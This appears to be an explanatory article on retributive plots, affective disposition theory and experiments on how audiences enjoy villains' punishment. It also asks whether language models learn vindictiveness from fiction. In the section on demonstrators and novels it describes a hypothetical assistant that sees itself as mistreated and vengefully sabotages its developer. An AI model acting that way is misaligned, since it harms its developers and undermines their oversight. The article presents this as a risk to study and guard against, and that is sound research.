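# Retributive plots, audience enjoyment of villains' punishment, and what language models learn from them

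## What is a retributive plot, and why would a language model learn from one?

A retributive plot is a story in which a wrongdoer suffers harm for an earlier wrong, whether through revenge, legal punishment or fate. Psychologists study why audiences enjoy such stories, and critics disagree about whether storytelling needs the conflicts that drive them. A newer question is whether large language models, the programs behind AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from these stories that hurting someone back is normal and satisfying. The models learn to write from enormous quantities of human text, including fiction, so they could in principle absorb that idea.

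Alexandre Dumas's *The Count of Monte Cristo*, a French novel of the 1840s, is a familiar example of a retributive plot. Two jealous acquaintances denounce a young sailor, Edmond Dantès, as a traitor, and a prosecutor who believes him innocent imprisons him for life to protect his own career. Dantès escapes after fourteen years, finds a hidden treasure and returns to society as a wealthy count whom almost nobody recognises. He then ruins all three men. One shoots himself, one goes mad, and the last loses his fortune and repents, after which the Count lets him go.

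### Revenge, punishment, deterrence and spite

Dantès takes revenge on the three men. In *Private Revenge and its Relation to Punishment*, the philosopher Brian Rosebury (2009) defines revenge broadly as deliberately injuring someone out of resentment for an injury that person did to the revenger, or to somebody whose injury the revenger resents. Other philosophers reserve the word for retaliation that is excessive, cold-blooded or malicious, and their restrictions sometimes contradict one another. Rosebury's definition covers pedantic tit-for-tat as well as the bloodier acts of Jacobean tragedy, but it excludes harm to people whom the revenger knows, or ought to know, to be innocent. Late in the novel, the prosecutor's wife, whom the Count has supplied with poison, kills herself and her young son. The boy's death falls outside Rosebury's definition, and it makes the Count wonder whether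 he has gone too far.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Punishment* (2001) defines legal punishment as treatment meant both to burden and to condemn, imposed on a supposed offender for a supposed crime by a person or body that claims the authority to do so. A parking ticket is a mere penalty because it burdens without condemning. The Count's revenge does both, but nobody has authorised him, and that is all Rosebury means by calling revenge "private". On the day of a public execution in Rome, a young traveller named Franz complains to the Count that his theory makes him "judge and executioner" of his own cause. The Count objects that the guillotine gives a murderer a few moments of pain in return for years of someone else's suffering.

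Both revenge and punishment can be meant to deter, which is to harm or threaten someone so that he, or others who hear of it, will refrain from future wrongs. Thomas Hobbes, whom Rosebury quotes, wanted legal punishment to aim at "terrour" and thought that revenge with no eye to future benefit served no purpose. The Count would fail Hobbes's test, because he works behind false names and reveals himself to each enemy only as the revenge closes. Parisians who hear of the three disasters therefore have no reason to take them as a warning.

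A thought experiment in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Retributive Justice* (2014) separates deterrence from the wish to see a wrongdoer suffer. A judge must sentence a rapist who has since become too ill to offend again. The judge could let him enjoy himself on a tropical island if he regularly poses in prison clothes for videos that persuade the public he is serving hard time. The videos can still deter other people as long as nobody discovers the trick. Anyone who feels that the man should get something worse wants it for a reason other than deterrence or public safety.

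That reason need not be hatred. In philosophy, retributivism is the view that wrongdoers deserve proportionate punishment, that it is good in itself for a legitimate punisher to give it to them, and that it is wrong to punish the innocent or to punish the guilty too much. Robert Nozick, whom the same entry quotes, thought that revenge involves pleasure in another's suffering, whereas retribution involves either no particular feeling or pleasure at justice being done. Rosebury rejects the claim about revenge. A mother whose child has been murdered may want only to end the killer's life, and may take no pleasure in doing it or in any pain it causes. The counterexample looks sound, but Nozick's distinction between the two pleasures is still useful for thinking about audiences, because people who cheer when a villain falls might be feeling either one, and we can't tell which from the cheering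 alone.

Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023) wrote *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* for the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group concerned with the worst outcomes that advanced AI could bring. They count an agent as spiteful if, at least under some conditions, it has an intrinsic motivation to frustrate other agents' preferences, meaning that the frustration is itself the goal. An agent may be spiteful towards everyone, towards a particular group, or only towards agents who, in its view, have wronged it or broken some norm. They call this last form retributivism or vengefulness, and it requires valuing the harm intrinsically, so punishing a norm-breaker for instrumental reasons does not count. Rosebury uses "spite" more narrowly, for vindictive pleasure in another's suffering. The definition from Macé and colleagues is easier to apply to a machine because it does not require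 pleasure.

Macé and colleagues use "retributivism" for a motive, while philosophers use it for a theory of justice, but the two overlap. On a literal reading, a judge who values deserved suffering for its own sake would count as spiteful, however careful she was about proportion and proof. Some critics of retributivism would agree; the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites one who finds it "barbaric" to think that inflicting suffering has intrinsic value. Retributivists reply that suffering can have a different moral value when someone deserves it. Macé and colleagues want AI systems to remain able to punish uncooperative behaviour in order to deter it, but they think it fairly clear that no AI should punish out of a desire to harm the transgressor for its own sake.

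Vindictive retaliation means harming someone for a past wrong because one wants that person to suffer, rather than to deter wrongdoing or repair the damage. The Count's revenge fits this definition, since he tells Franz that he would repay "a slow, profound, eternal torture" with the same if he could. Rosebury's bereaved mother does not fit it, because she is indifferent to what the killer feels. Retaliation need not be excessive to be vindictive. The Count asks for an eye for an eye, which is a rule of proportion, but he still wants the suffering for its own sake.

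Someone who punishes for revenge may act just like someone who punishes to deter future harm. Psychologists face this problem when they study people, who can cite deterrence whether or not it motivated them. *Revenge* (Jackson, Choi and Gelfand, 2019), a review of research on why people retaliate, describes situations in which the two motives should lead to different behavior, in a passage that Macé and colleagues quote. One is a game against a partner the player will never meet again, where retaliation cannot lead to better treatment later. Another is the choice of how severely to punish, which should depend on future harm if the motive is deterrence and on the size of the original wrong if it is payback. Macé and colleagues wrote that AI research still needed good tests of this kind, perhaps including ways to examine a system's reasoning behind a punishment.

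### How a language model becomes an assistant

A language model is a very large mathematical function that takes a stretch of text and returns a probability for every word (strictly, every word or fragment of a word) that might come next. Developers begin with pretraining. They run the function over a corpus, a huge collection of books, news articles, computer code, forum threads and other documents, and keep adjusting its internal numbers so that the word which really came next gets a higher probability. The quantity they drive down is the cross-entropy loss:

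loss = − Σ log p(word *t* | all the words before it)

The actual next word adds about 0.7 to the loss if the model gave it a probability of one half, and about 4.6 if the model gave it a probability of one in a hundred. The loss doesn't measure whether the words are true or kind, so it is calculated the same way for a line in which a hero spares his enemy as for one in which he drowns him.

Predicting text well takes some grasp of people. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives an example in which a model from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, continues a story. Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job, not knowing that he has been pursuing it himself. In the model's ending, David writes a lukewarm reference. To produce that ending, the model needs some representation of what Linda believes and what David wants. By the same reasoning,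 a model would predict the later chapters of Dumas's *The Count of Monte Cristo* better if it represented the Count's grudge, his patience and his preference for slow methods.

Researchers call such a simulated character a persona. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii et al., 2026) defines it as the hidden characteristics, such as traits, values and style, that persist across one speaker's documents. Someone who writes formally at work and casually to friends can still have a single persona if their values stay the same, and the persona and situation together then predict their behaviour. Identifying the speaker makes the next words easier to predict, so several researchers suspect that pretraining teaches models to simulate whole characters, both real and invented. Anthropic's *The persona selection model* compares a persona to Hamlet, whose goals and beliefs people can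 discuss without thinking that he exists. They can likewise discuss a persona's goals and beliefs without attributing them to the software that produces it.

A base model, meaning one that has had only pretraining, continues documents. Developers can get rudimentary help from it by giving it a document laid out as a dialogue between a user and an "Assistant", and letting it write the Assistant's lines. Post-training is the further work that makes those lines reliably useful. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) lists what it may include:

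- supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from selected example conversations;
- reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a second model, trained on people's judgements of answers, scores the first model's answers and so steers it;
- constitutional training, in which developers train the model against a written specification of how it should behave.

The character that results, "an AI assistant", is the persona most users meet.

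It is unclear how closely the finished assistant resembles the characters in its pretraining data. Marks and colleagues hold that post-training selects and refines a persona the model can already simulate, rather than building one from nothing. Minder and colleagues describe a view in which the assistant is a patchwork of many speakers, and its values come from whatever the pieces contained. Pretraining accounts for the vast majority of the data a model sees, so the assistant has many characters to inherit from. But Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour the persona account explains, and Anthropic notes that post-training was already becoming longer and more intensive in 2025, which might make later systems less like personas.

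### From a demonstrator who retaliates to a novel about revenge

Macé and colleagues proposed a more direct way for a system to acquire spite. Suppose developers train it to imitate a person who often retaliates even when retaliation brings no benefit. A system that simply wanted to harm offenders would imitate this person well, so training might select for that desire. They also describe routes that do not depend on imitation. A spiteful agent may get its way because opponents believe it will accept heavy losses in a fight. A training contest that keeps only the top scorer rewards sabotaging rivals. And a motive that suited one setting may generalise badly to another, as human vengefulness perhaps did if it began as a deterrent and then extended beyond that use.

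The imitation argument applies to novels only with extra assumptions. It is clearest when a system has to copy the conduct of a single demonstrator. A corpus includes the Count alongside many people who forgive, sue or forget, and a model can predict all of them without adopting any of their motives, much as a novelist can write a murderer. The Count's outlook would matter in practice only if something led the model to give it to the Assistant. Marks and colleagues sketch one possibility, which roughly follows Dumas's plot. If the model represents the Assistant as a being that humans have mistreated, for instance by forcing menial work on it, the model may also write that character as resentful, and the assistant might then "vengefully" sabotage its developer. They present this as a risk to guard against.

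The case for worrying about retributive fiction thus depends on a chain of claims:

1. Audiences enjoy seeing wrongdoers punished.
2. Storytellers therefore supply it.
3. The corpora that train language models therefore contain a great deal of it.
4. Models learn from it that vindictive retaliation is normal and satisfying.
5. Assistants act on what the models have learned.

Each step in the argument from audience enjoyment to a model's behavior could be wrong even if the others are right. Affective disposition theory ties enjoyment of a story to how much we like its characters and what happens to them. It predicts pleasure when a disliked character suffers, but that pleasure might be relief or satisfaction at justice. Writers may use revenge for reasons unrelated to that pleasure, since a grievance gives a hero a goal that can sustain a long novel. Fiction may make up only a small share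 of a corpus. A model may learn how avengers behave only as a fact about novels, or it may learn that revenge does harm, because Dumas's *The Count of Monte Cristo* also includes a boy's death that results from the Count's revenge. Post-training may leave the Assistant with none of the Count's traits.

To show that stories make an assistant vindictive, one would have to change the stories in its training corpus, hold the rest of the training fixed, and see whether the assistant's behaviour changed. Finding a vindictive assistant would not be enough, because vindictiveness could also come from competitive training or from real quarrels on web forums. For the same reason, assistants could still be vindictive even if one step in the argument from stories to their behaviour failed.

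## Why do audiences enjoy seeing a disliked character suffer?

Media psychologists usually explain this enjoyment with affective disposition theory. According to the standard version, people come to like or dislike characters largely by judging their behavior, then hope that those they like do well and those they dislike suffer. A villain's downfall pleases an audience for much the same reason as a hero's rescue, because the audience has been hoping for both.

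The communication researchers Dolf Zillmann and Joanne Cantor first set out the theory in 1976, in a chapter about humour. They proposed that a joke at somebody's expense is funnier to people who dislike that person. A year later they reported an experiment on drama, summarised in *Soap opera exposure and enjoyment* (Weber, Tamborini and colleagues, 2008). Zillmann and Cantor varied how likeable a character was and whether he met with good or bad fortune. Viewers expressed joy when the likeable character benefited or the unpleasant one came to harm, and sorrow when the fortunes were reversed.

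### From a character's act to the viewer's enjoyment

Zillmann later divided the process into seven stages. *Moral Intuition Prominence in Narratives Shapes Audience Attention and Affective Dispositions* (Baldwin, 2022) describes them in order. The prosecutor in Dumas's *The Count of Monte Cristo* can serve as an example.

1. The reader sees a character act and works out his purpose. The prosecutor sends an innocent man to prison to protect his own career.
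2. The reader judges the act morally, and in this case disapproves.
3. Disapproval turns into dislike, just as approval would have turned into liking. The reader now has a disposition towards the prosecutor.
4. Hopes and fears follow. The reader hopes that the prosecutor will come to grief and fears that he will get away with it.
5. The outcome arrives. The prosecutor finds his wife and son dead and goes mad.
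6. The reader feels pleasure if the outcome fits the disposition and displeasure if it does not.
7. The reader decides whether the outcome was just. A just outcome makes the reader like the story more, and an unjust one makes the reader like it less.

A reader can respond differently at each of the last two stages. Someone who is glad to see the prosecutor ruined may still think that his ruin did not justify a child's death.

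Zillmann thought that audiences constantly judge characters morally, with each viewer acting as "a moral monitor who applauds or condemns the intentions and actions of characters" (quoted in OnFiction's *Enjoying Characters Who Behave Well*, 2011). These judgements explain how viewers can enjoy suffering that would normally distress them. People tend to share the feelings of characters they like, so a hero's pain hurts them a little. They react the opposite way to characters they dislike, enjoying a villain's pain and feeling annoyed by his happiness, which psychologists call counter-empathy. Because the dislike began as moral disapproval, viewers can also feel entitled to their pleasure.

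### A worked example

The core of the theory fits into one line of arithmetic:

enjoyment = disposition × outcome

Suppose a viewer scores each character from −3 (strong dislike) to +3 (strong liking), and scores what happens to them on the same scale, from disaster to triumph. If a villain rated −3 suffers an outcome rated −2, the product is (−3) × (−2) = +6. If the villain prospers at +2, the product is −6. For a hero rated +3, the signs are reversed.

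| | Suffers (−2) | Prospers (+2) |
|---|---|---|
| Hero (+3) | −6 | +6 |
| Villain (−3) | +6 | −6 |

Viewers neither enjoy nor regret what happens to a character they feel nothing about. A writer who wants a satisfying downfall therefore has to make the audience dislike the character first, and small acts may be enough. OnFiction's rule of thumb for a thriller with a confusing plot is that the real villain is the man who treats an underling with disdain.

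The formula omits viewers' final judgement about whether the outcome is just. If enjoyment were only a product of two numbers, a villain could never suffer too much, but experiments that varied the severity of a punishment found that many viewers object when it goes too far. The formula also treats liking as fixed, although viewers change their minds about characters, and it covers only the moment when the outcome arrives, not the hours of hope and fear before it. It also leaves out the jokes, the acting and the puzzle of who did it.

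It also gives the same +6 whether the viewer feels relief, satisfaction at justice or pleasure in the villain's pain. Zillmann's stages fit satisfaction at justice best, since viewers make moral judgements near the beginning and again at the end. But a viewer's dislike may outlast the moral judgement that produced it, and most tests of the theory have measured how much people enjoy an outcome, not which of these pleasures they feel.

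### Tests with crime clips, a soap opera and a short story

Raney and Bryant (2002), in *Moral Judgment and Crime Drama*, thought that earlier research had concentrated on feelings about characters and neglected reasoning about justice. They proposed that viewers judge both the characters and the punishment, and that enjoyment depends on both judgements. To test this, they showed 71 people an eight-minute video summarising the plot of an invented film. In the film, an arrogant college basketball star attacks his kindly old coach, is wounded in a scuffle with a security guard, and gets two years in prison.

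Viewers who felt more sympathy for the coach enjoyed the video more (β = .36), and so did viewers who thought the player deserved his punishment (β = .27). A β of .36 means that a viewer one standard deviation above average in sympathy tended to score about a third of a standard deviation higher in enjoyment, with the other judgement held constant. The two judgements were nearly independent and together accounted for 21.3% of the variation in enjoyment. Since everyone saw the same video, the study can't establish that either judgement caused the enjoyment. Raney and Bryant measured feelings about the characters only through sympathy for the victim, so their result is only weak evidence about the effect of disliking the attacker.

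In *Moral judgment as a predictor of enjoyment of crime drama*, Raney (2002) gave 139 people questionnaires about social justice, then showed each person one of two clips from a film about crime and punishment. Research of this kind typically measures punitiveness (support for severe sentences) and vigilantism (approval of private citizens who punish criminals themselves). The clips involved different crimes, and viewers enjoyed them about equally, but different moral attitudes predicted enjoyment of each. Two audiences can therefore enjoy a criminal's punishment equally while drawing on different ideas of justice.

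Weber and colleagues tested whether the theory held outside the laboratory, using a serial that viewers follow for months. They divided 527 students roughly evenly among ten successive weeks of an American daytime soap opera, and each student watched one week. The students rated how morally the twelve main characters behaved and how well or badly things turned out for them. From these ratings, the researchers calculated a weekly score for how far the show rewarded good behaviour and punished bad behaviour, giving more weight to the characters who mattered most to the plot. They compared these scores with 4,326 responses to a telephone survey of the show's viewers and with Nielsen audience ratings for women aged 18 to 24.

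In weeks with higher scores, viewers reported more enjoyment and the ratings were higher. The students who judged the characters were not the viewers who reported their enjoyment, so a student's good mood could not have raised both sets of numbers. Still, there were only ten weekly scores, all from one soap opera, and much else in a soap opera changes from week to week.

Grizzard, Lewis and colleagues, in *Disposition Theory in Popular Films*, found a more serious problem with the score. By their account, the formula multiplies a character's morality by his outcome and then squares the result, which turns negative numbers positive. An immoral character (−2) who prospers (+2) gets −4, which becomes 16 when squared. A moral character (+2) who prospers (+2) also gets 16, although the theory predicts that viewers will resent the immoral character's success. If they have described the formula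 correctly, part of the soap opera result may mean only that people watch more when extreme characters have extreme fortunes, deserved or not.

The same researchers removed the squaring and applied the formula to plot summaries of 86 films released between 1999 and 2008. Films that rewarded good characters and punished bad ones tended to earn more in American cinemas, but the correlation was weak (r = .22), and it fell to a statistically insignificant .08 after controlling for budget. The researchers suggest that producers may reject stories with very unjust endings before they reach cinemas, which would hide any effect on ticket sales. But their sample included some films with thoroughly unjust endings. Ticket sales are also a crude measure of enjoyment, since people buy tickets before they know how a film ends.

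The most complete test so far is an experiment by Grizzard, Francemone and colleagues (2023), in *A comprehensive experimental test of the affective disposition theory of drama*. Earlier studies had mostly tested only one half of the theory. The researchers preregistered their hypotheses and methods, then had participants read one of eight versions of a three-act story. The main character behaved morally or immorally in the first act, behaved morally or immorally in the third, and then met with a good or a bad outcome. The researchers could therefore change how readers felt about the character separately from what happened to him.

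The results followed the theory closely. Moral behaviour made readers like the character, and readers who liked him hoped that things would go well for him. Their reaction to the outcome then depended on whether they liked him, as the multiplication in the formula implies. The theory predicted how much readers liked the ending better than it predicted how much they enjoyed or appreciated the story as a whole. (Researchers use "appreciation" for finding a story meaningful or moving, as opposed to fun.)

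That difference limits what we can conclude about retributive plots. The experiment supports the idea that people like an ending in which a bad character comes to harm, but it gives weaker support to the idea that such an ending makes them enjoy the whole story. A reader may be pleased by the villain's fall and still find the book dull. Storytellers who want to please an audience may therefore have less reason to punish villains than the theory's popularity suggests.

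### Liking that comes before moral judgement

In Zillmann's sequence, viewers judge a character first and like or dislike him afterwards. Raney (2004), in *Expanding disposition theory*, argued that the order is often reversed. People who have seen many films have schemas, which are mental templates for familiar roles such as the hero and the villain. They can recognise the hero as soon as he appears, and they like him because he is the hero. They then interpret his later behaviour generously, because the film is more fun if they keep liking him.

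Matthew Grizzard and other researchers have tested the first part of this argument with pictures. *Character Gender and Disposition Formation in Narratives* describes their method and extends it to female characters. The villainous version of a character has black clothes, black hair, a stern or angry expression and a facial scar, while the heroic version has lighter clothes, brown or blond hair, a relaxed expression and no scar. In several studies, people rated the heroic-looking character as more moral before they had read any story about the characters.

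Participants then read about a runaway trolley heading for five workers. The character can divert it onto a track where it will kill one person, or he can do nothing. Most people think diverting the trolley is more moral, and readers' opinion of the character depends heavily on his choice. The experiments therefore support both routes to liking, because people judge first by appearance and then by conduct. In the version with female characters, which had 270 participants, hero and villain costumes worked equally well for male and female characters. Conduct made more difference to readers' judgements of women. The researchers had predicted a smaller difference for women because real courts tend to give them shorter sentences.

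A viewer who dislikes a character because of his scar and black coat may be ready to enjoy his suffering before he has done anything to deserve it. The picture experiments don't test this directly, since they measured moral ratings rather than pleasure at a punishment, but it follows from combining their results with the rest of the theory. If it is true, the pleasure of seeing a villain punished can depend on casting and costume as well as on whether the punishment is just.

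Raney's claim that people go on to excuse the characters they like has less support. In *The dynamics of moral judgment and emotional disposition regarding characters*, a student experiment at the University of Twente, Ellinghaus (2012) used different film scenes to make participants like or dislike a character, then showed them a scene in which the character behaved questionably. Participants formed their feelings without first judging him morally, as Raney had proposed, and some found ways to justify the bad behaviour. But those feelings had no measurable effect on how harshly they judged it. Conduct also matters with characters audiences already know well. *The Impact of Moral Expectancy Violations on Audiences' Parasocial Relationships* surveyed adults before and after the release of a new film in a popular series, and found that immoral behaviour in the film weakened their attachment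 to the characters responsible.

### Antiheroes

An antihero is a protagonist with serious moral flaws, such as the mafia boss Tony Soprano in *The Sopranos*. Millions of people spent years hoping that Tony would get away with his crimes, which affective disposition theory has trouble explaining. According to the theory, viewers come to like characters by approving of what they do, so they should dislike a man who orders murders and be pleased when he suffers.

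In three studies reported in *Exploring How We Enjoy Antihero Narratives*, Shafer and Raney (2012) found that moral judgement may matter less to the enjoyment of antihero stories than the theory predicts. People responded differently to antihero stories after seeing a similar one, which suggests that audiences learn a template for the antihero as they do for the hero. Enjoyment also depended on whether the story offered cues for moral disengagement, the psychologist Albert Bandura's term for the ways people make bad conduct feel acceptable, such as playing down the harm or blaming the victim. In *Do Dark Personalities Prefer Dark Characters?*, Kjeldgaard-Christiansen, Fiskaali and colleagues (2020) give the example of *Breaking Bad* viewers, who can excuse the drug maker Walter White because his rivals are even less scrupulous.

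Janicke and Raney (2015) studied reactions to Jack Bauer, the antihero of the American thriller *24*, who protects his country and his family, often by morally questionable means. They showed a 42-minute summary of the first season to 40 fans and 61 people who rarely or never watched the series. Fans enjoyed the summary more, averaging 8.00 on an 11-point scale against 5.85 for the others. Among fans, sympathy for Bauer was the strongest predictor of enjoyment (β = .61). Fans who judged his behaviour to be more immoral also enjoyed the summary more (β = −.39 for moral approval), the opposite of what Zillmann's sequence predicts.

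Janicke and Raney interpret this as moral disengagement for the sake of enjoyment. That interpretation is a little strained. Fans who were explaining away Bauer's conduct should have rated it as more acceptable, but those who enjoyed the summary most saw that he was behaving badly and didn't mind, or perhaps liked him for it. The finding also needs repeating, because the analysis used seven predictors with only 40 fans. In the same analysis, viewers' answers about whether the villain deserved his punishment did not significantly predict enjoyment, for fans or for anyone else. Raney and Bryant had found that such answers did predict enjoyment for the basketball video, so the judgement of justice may matter less when viewers are strongly attached to the person doing the punishing.

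Researchers also disagree about where moral disengagement belongs in the sequence. Krakowiak and Tsay's *The Role of Moral Disengagement in the Enjoyment of Real and Fictional Characters*, an online survey of 312 people, places it between liking a character and enjoying the story. Janicke and Raney's *Modeling the Antihero Narrative Enjoyment Process*, in which 234 people watched one of three full-length antihero films, places it earlier. In their model, people who are more willing to accept violence find it easier to disengage morally, which lets them identify with the antihero, like him and enjoy the film. Both orders are plausible, and questionnaires after a film are a poor way to decide between them.

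An experiment by Mina Tsay-Vogel and K. Maja Krakowiak suggests a different reason for liking flawed characters. According to Boston University's *Allure of the Antihero*, they asked some participants to write about things they were proud of having done, and others to write about things they were ashamed of. All of them then read a story about a morally ambiguous character. Those who had written about their misdeeds enjoyed the story more, perhaps because it was comforting to read about someone no better than themselves.

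### Viewers who side with the villain

A reader of OnFiction's post wondered whether a "good" character might just be one who is "like us". Kjeldgaard-Christiansen and colleagues tested a similar idea with outright villains. They surveyed 1,805 people in North America and kept 1,585 after removing careless or invalid responses. They measured three personality traits that psychologists call the dark triad: narcissism (a sense of superiority and a need for admiration), Machiavellianism (a cynical readiness to manipulate others) and psychopathy (callousness and poor self-control). They also asked 22 questions about attitudes to fictional villains, including whether respondents sympathised with villains, found them fascinating or wanted them to succeed.

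All three traits correlated with warmer attitudes to villains, at .50 for psychopathy, .44 for Machiavellianism and .29 for narcissism. Psychopathy correlated most strongly (.59) with a group of questions the researchers called identification, which included wanting the villain to achieve his goals and feeling similar to him. One of the nine statements on the psychopathy scale was "People who mess with me always regret it", so some people who side with villains also seem to see themselves as people who retaliate.

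The researchers also considered whether villains appeal to ambitious people because villains are powerful and make things happen. Ambition correlated with liking villains, but the link almost vanished when the researchers controlled for ambition that came without concern for other people. They concluded that a villain's immorality is part of the attraction for viewers who share some of it, and that earlier researchers were wrong to assume that audiences enjoy villains only by overlooking their bad qualities.

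This is a smaller problem for affective disposition theory than it seems. Zillmann thought that people's moral standards vary a great deal, and by his account a viewer who approves of ruthlessness should like a ruthless character. In the worked example, such a viewer might rate the villain +1 instead of −3, so an outcome of −2 would yield −2 instead of +6. The survey does make it harder to assume that all viewers share conventional morals. But it asked about villains in general and did not measure how anyone felt when a particular villain died.

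Most respondents did not side with villains. On a scale from 1 to 5, the average answer was 1.92 for identification, 2.63 for empathy and 3.42 for fascination. People can be fascinated by a villain and still want him to lose. Kjeldgaard-Christiansen and colleagues review film scholars who have described several sources of this fascination. Hannibal Lecter, the cannibal psychiatrist in *The Silence of the Lambs*, is witty and learned, and he helps the heroine. Audiences can also admire Heath Ledger's performance as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* without wishing the Joker well. "Liking a character" can mean any of these things, so a questionnaire that doesn't distinguish between them may count people who love to watch a villain as people who want him to escape.

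### Why audiences want good characters to do bad things

In the experiment by Grizzard, Francemone and colleagues, readers who liked a character wanted him to act immorally if that would improve his chances of a good outcome. This result bears directly on heroes who take revenge. It fits Raney's idea that people put their attachment to a character ahead of their moral standards. It also follows from the theory, because liking produces hope, and someone who badly wants the hero to win has a reason to want whatever will help him.

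The earlier arithmetic gives a sense of how strong that reason could be. Suppose the viewer's liking is +3 for the hero and −3 for the villain. If the hero refuses to cheat and loses, with an outcome of −2, while the villain prospers at +2, the viewer gets −6 from each of them, or −12 in all. If the hero cheats and wins, the viewer's liking for him falls to +2, but his outcome is +2 and the villain's is −2. The viewer then gets +4 from the hero's success and +6 from the villain's defeat, or +10 in all. Losing some respect for the hero reduces the viewer's enjoyment by two points, but the victory adds far more than that. The values are arbitrary, but the loss will usually look small if the audience starts out liking the hero a good deal and hates his enemy.

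Audiences may also find some kinds of wrongdoing easier to accept in a hero. Eden, Oliver and colleagues (2015), in *Perceptions of Moral Violations and Personality Traits Among Heroes and Villains*, asked people to choose heroes and villains from film and television and rate them in five areas of morality: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. Heroes tended to break the norms of authority and purity, while villains tended to break those of care and loyalty. An avenger who defies the police to punish his brother's killer violates authority but stays loyal, as heroes typically do. He also deliberately hurts someone, which is more typical of a villain, but the audience has little sympathy for the killer.

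A writer can make the avenger's choice easier to approve of by stressing one value over another. In the stories Baldwin used in an experiment, respect for leaders conflicted with kindness, and the protagonist could uphold one only by violating the other. The more a story emphasised one value, the less the other was on people's minds and the less it affected their approval of what the protagonist did. These stories were not about revenge, but a revenge story could plausibly work in the same way, by emphasising the hero's duty to the dead more than the harm he does to the living.

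It is less certain that readers who want a hero to cheat would also want him to take revenge for its own sake. Cheating helps the hero get something, such as his freedom or his daughter's safety, and Grizzard and colleagues asked about immoral acts that made a good outcome more likely. Vindictive retaliation may bring him nothing except his enemy's suffering. The Count of Monte Cristo is already rich and free when he begins to ruin the men who betrayed him. A reader who wants him to go through with it must either count their suffering as a good outcome for him or want it for its own sake.

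The last scene of Janicke and Raney's summary of *24* comes closer to this kind of revenge. Jack Bauer shoots the main villain because he believes the man has killed his daughter, who is in fact alive. Fans rated the summary highly. But it also contained 40 minutes of other crimes, rescues and questionable decisions, and the researchers did not ask how much of the fans' enjoyment came from the shooting.

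## How much punishment do audiences want?

College students who read short stories written for an experiment liked an ending best when the punishment roughly matched the wrong. They expected more fun from endings in which the villain suffered more than he deserved, and they found forgiveness the most meaningful. The simplest form of affective disposition theory does not predict this pattern, since it puts no limit on how much of a villain's suffering an audience will enjoy.

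### Two princes and three endings

In 1975 Dolf Zillmann and Jennings Bryant tested how much punishment children want, using a fairy tale on videotape. A wicked prince locks his brother in a dungeon so that he can rule the whole kingdom alone. The good prince escapes, and each child then saw one of three endings, which Lewis (2012), in *Understanding Developmental Differences in the Appeal of Narratives*, describes:

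- in the forgiving ending, the good prince shares the kingdom with his brother after all;
- in the fitting ending, he banishes his brother and threatens him with the dungeon;
- in the harsh ending, he has his brother bound and driven out of the kingdom on pain of death.

Four-year-olds enjoyed the story more as the punishment grew more severe. Seven- and eight-year-olds most enjoyed the ending with a fitting punishment, and Raney and Bryant report that these children enjoyed the harsh and lenient endings appreciably less. The older children also disliked the wicked prince less after the harsh punishment and more after he was let off. Zillmann and Bryant attributed the first effect to pity and the second to resentment.

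Zillmann and Bryant explained the difference with Jean Piaget's theory of moral development. According to this theory, young children judge how bad a deed was by how severely it is punished, so a severe punishment always looks deserved. Piaget put it as "The sterner it is, the juster". By seven or eight, children can judge the deed for themselves and notice when the punishment is out of proportion.

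The experiment had only ten children in each condition, which is very few for a claim about how children develop. Four-year-olds may also understand more about proportion than Piaget thought. In *Enactment of Third-Party Punishment by 4-Year-Olds*, the children preferred to punish those who had behaved badly, and their remarks showed some understanding of which punishments were appropriate. An adult had shown them how to punish, so it's unclear whether they would have done it unprompted.

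Lewis repeated the fairy-tale experiment for a doctoral dissertation at Michigan State University. The original tape no longer existed, so he rebuilt the story as an illustrated slideshow, using the published description and correspondence with Bryant. He tested 305 children aged four to ten from around Lansing and divided them into two groups, under seven and seven or older. Each child rated the ending by pressing one of five faces.

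Both age groups liked the forgiving ending best. Among the younger children, it scored 0.65 points higher than the fitting ending and 0.68 higher than the harsh one. Among the older children, the gaps were 0.66 and 0.93. The younger group's result is the reverse of the 1975 result and comes from a much larger sample.

The children in Lewis's study may still have wanted the punishment to fit the crime, but disagreed with the researchers about which punishment did. They judged the "fitting" banishment to be about as severe as the harsh ending, and on average they thought the wicked prince had suffered too much. The older ones thought the forgiving ending was about right. Lewis had also added a scene to the original in which the princes' mother tells them a story with a moral, which could have changed what the children wanted.

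Half the children heard a moral about forgiving people, and half heard one about punishing fairly. Older children who heard the forgiveness moral enjoyed the forgiving ending and the fitting ending more, and the harsh ending less, than those who heard the fairness moral. Lewis found no such pattern among the younger children and inferred that they could not yet weigh one moral concern against another. But when he compared the two age groups directly, the difference was not statistically significant, so the claim about age remains unproven.

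At the end, Lewis showed the children a picture of the wicked prince as a hairy boar and asked how much they would have liked the same ending with this villain. Among the older children, the average rating of the forgiving ending fell from about 4.5 to about 3.1, making it the least popular ending instead of the most popular, while the rating of the banishment barely changed. Repeating the question probably doesn't explain the drop, because it should have lowered the ratings of all three endings about equally. The children seem to have been less willing to see a villain forgiven once he looked disgusting, although his crime was the same.

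### The stolen fifty dollars

Matthew Grizzard, whose research on heroic and villainous costumes is described above, suspected that "liking" a story could mean several things. He told The Lantern, Ohio State University's student newspaper, that an earlier study had measured only liking, and that he wanted to separate pleasure from more thoughtful responses. He and his colleagues collected their data in 2017 and published the results as *Narrative Retribution and Cognitive Processing*. Neuroscience News describes the paper in *Revenge is more enjoyable than forgiveness; at least in stories*.

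The researchers gave 184 college students 15 short narratives and told them that these were plots for possible television episodes. In a third of the stories the victim treated the wrongdoer kindly, in a third the punishment matched the wrong, and in a third it went well beyond it. In one story, somebody steals $50 from a co-worker. Each student read one of three endings:

- under-retribution: the victim buys the thief a coffee;
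- equitable retribution: the victim steals a $50 bottle of whiskey from the thief;
- over-retribution: the victim steals the money back and also downloads pornography onto the thief's work computer.

After each story the students clicked "like" or "dislike" as soon as they had decided, and the computer timed them. Once they had read all 15, they rated how much they would enjoy each story and how much they would appreciate it, in the sense of finding it meaningful or moving.

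| | Forgiveness | Fitting punishment | Excessive punishment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liking | lower | highest | lower |
| Time to decide | longer | shortest | longer |
| Expected enjoyment | lowest | middle | highest |
| Expected appreciation | highest | lower | lower |

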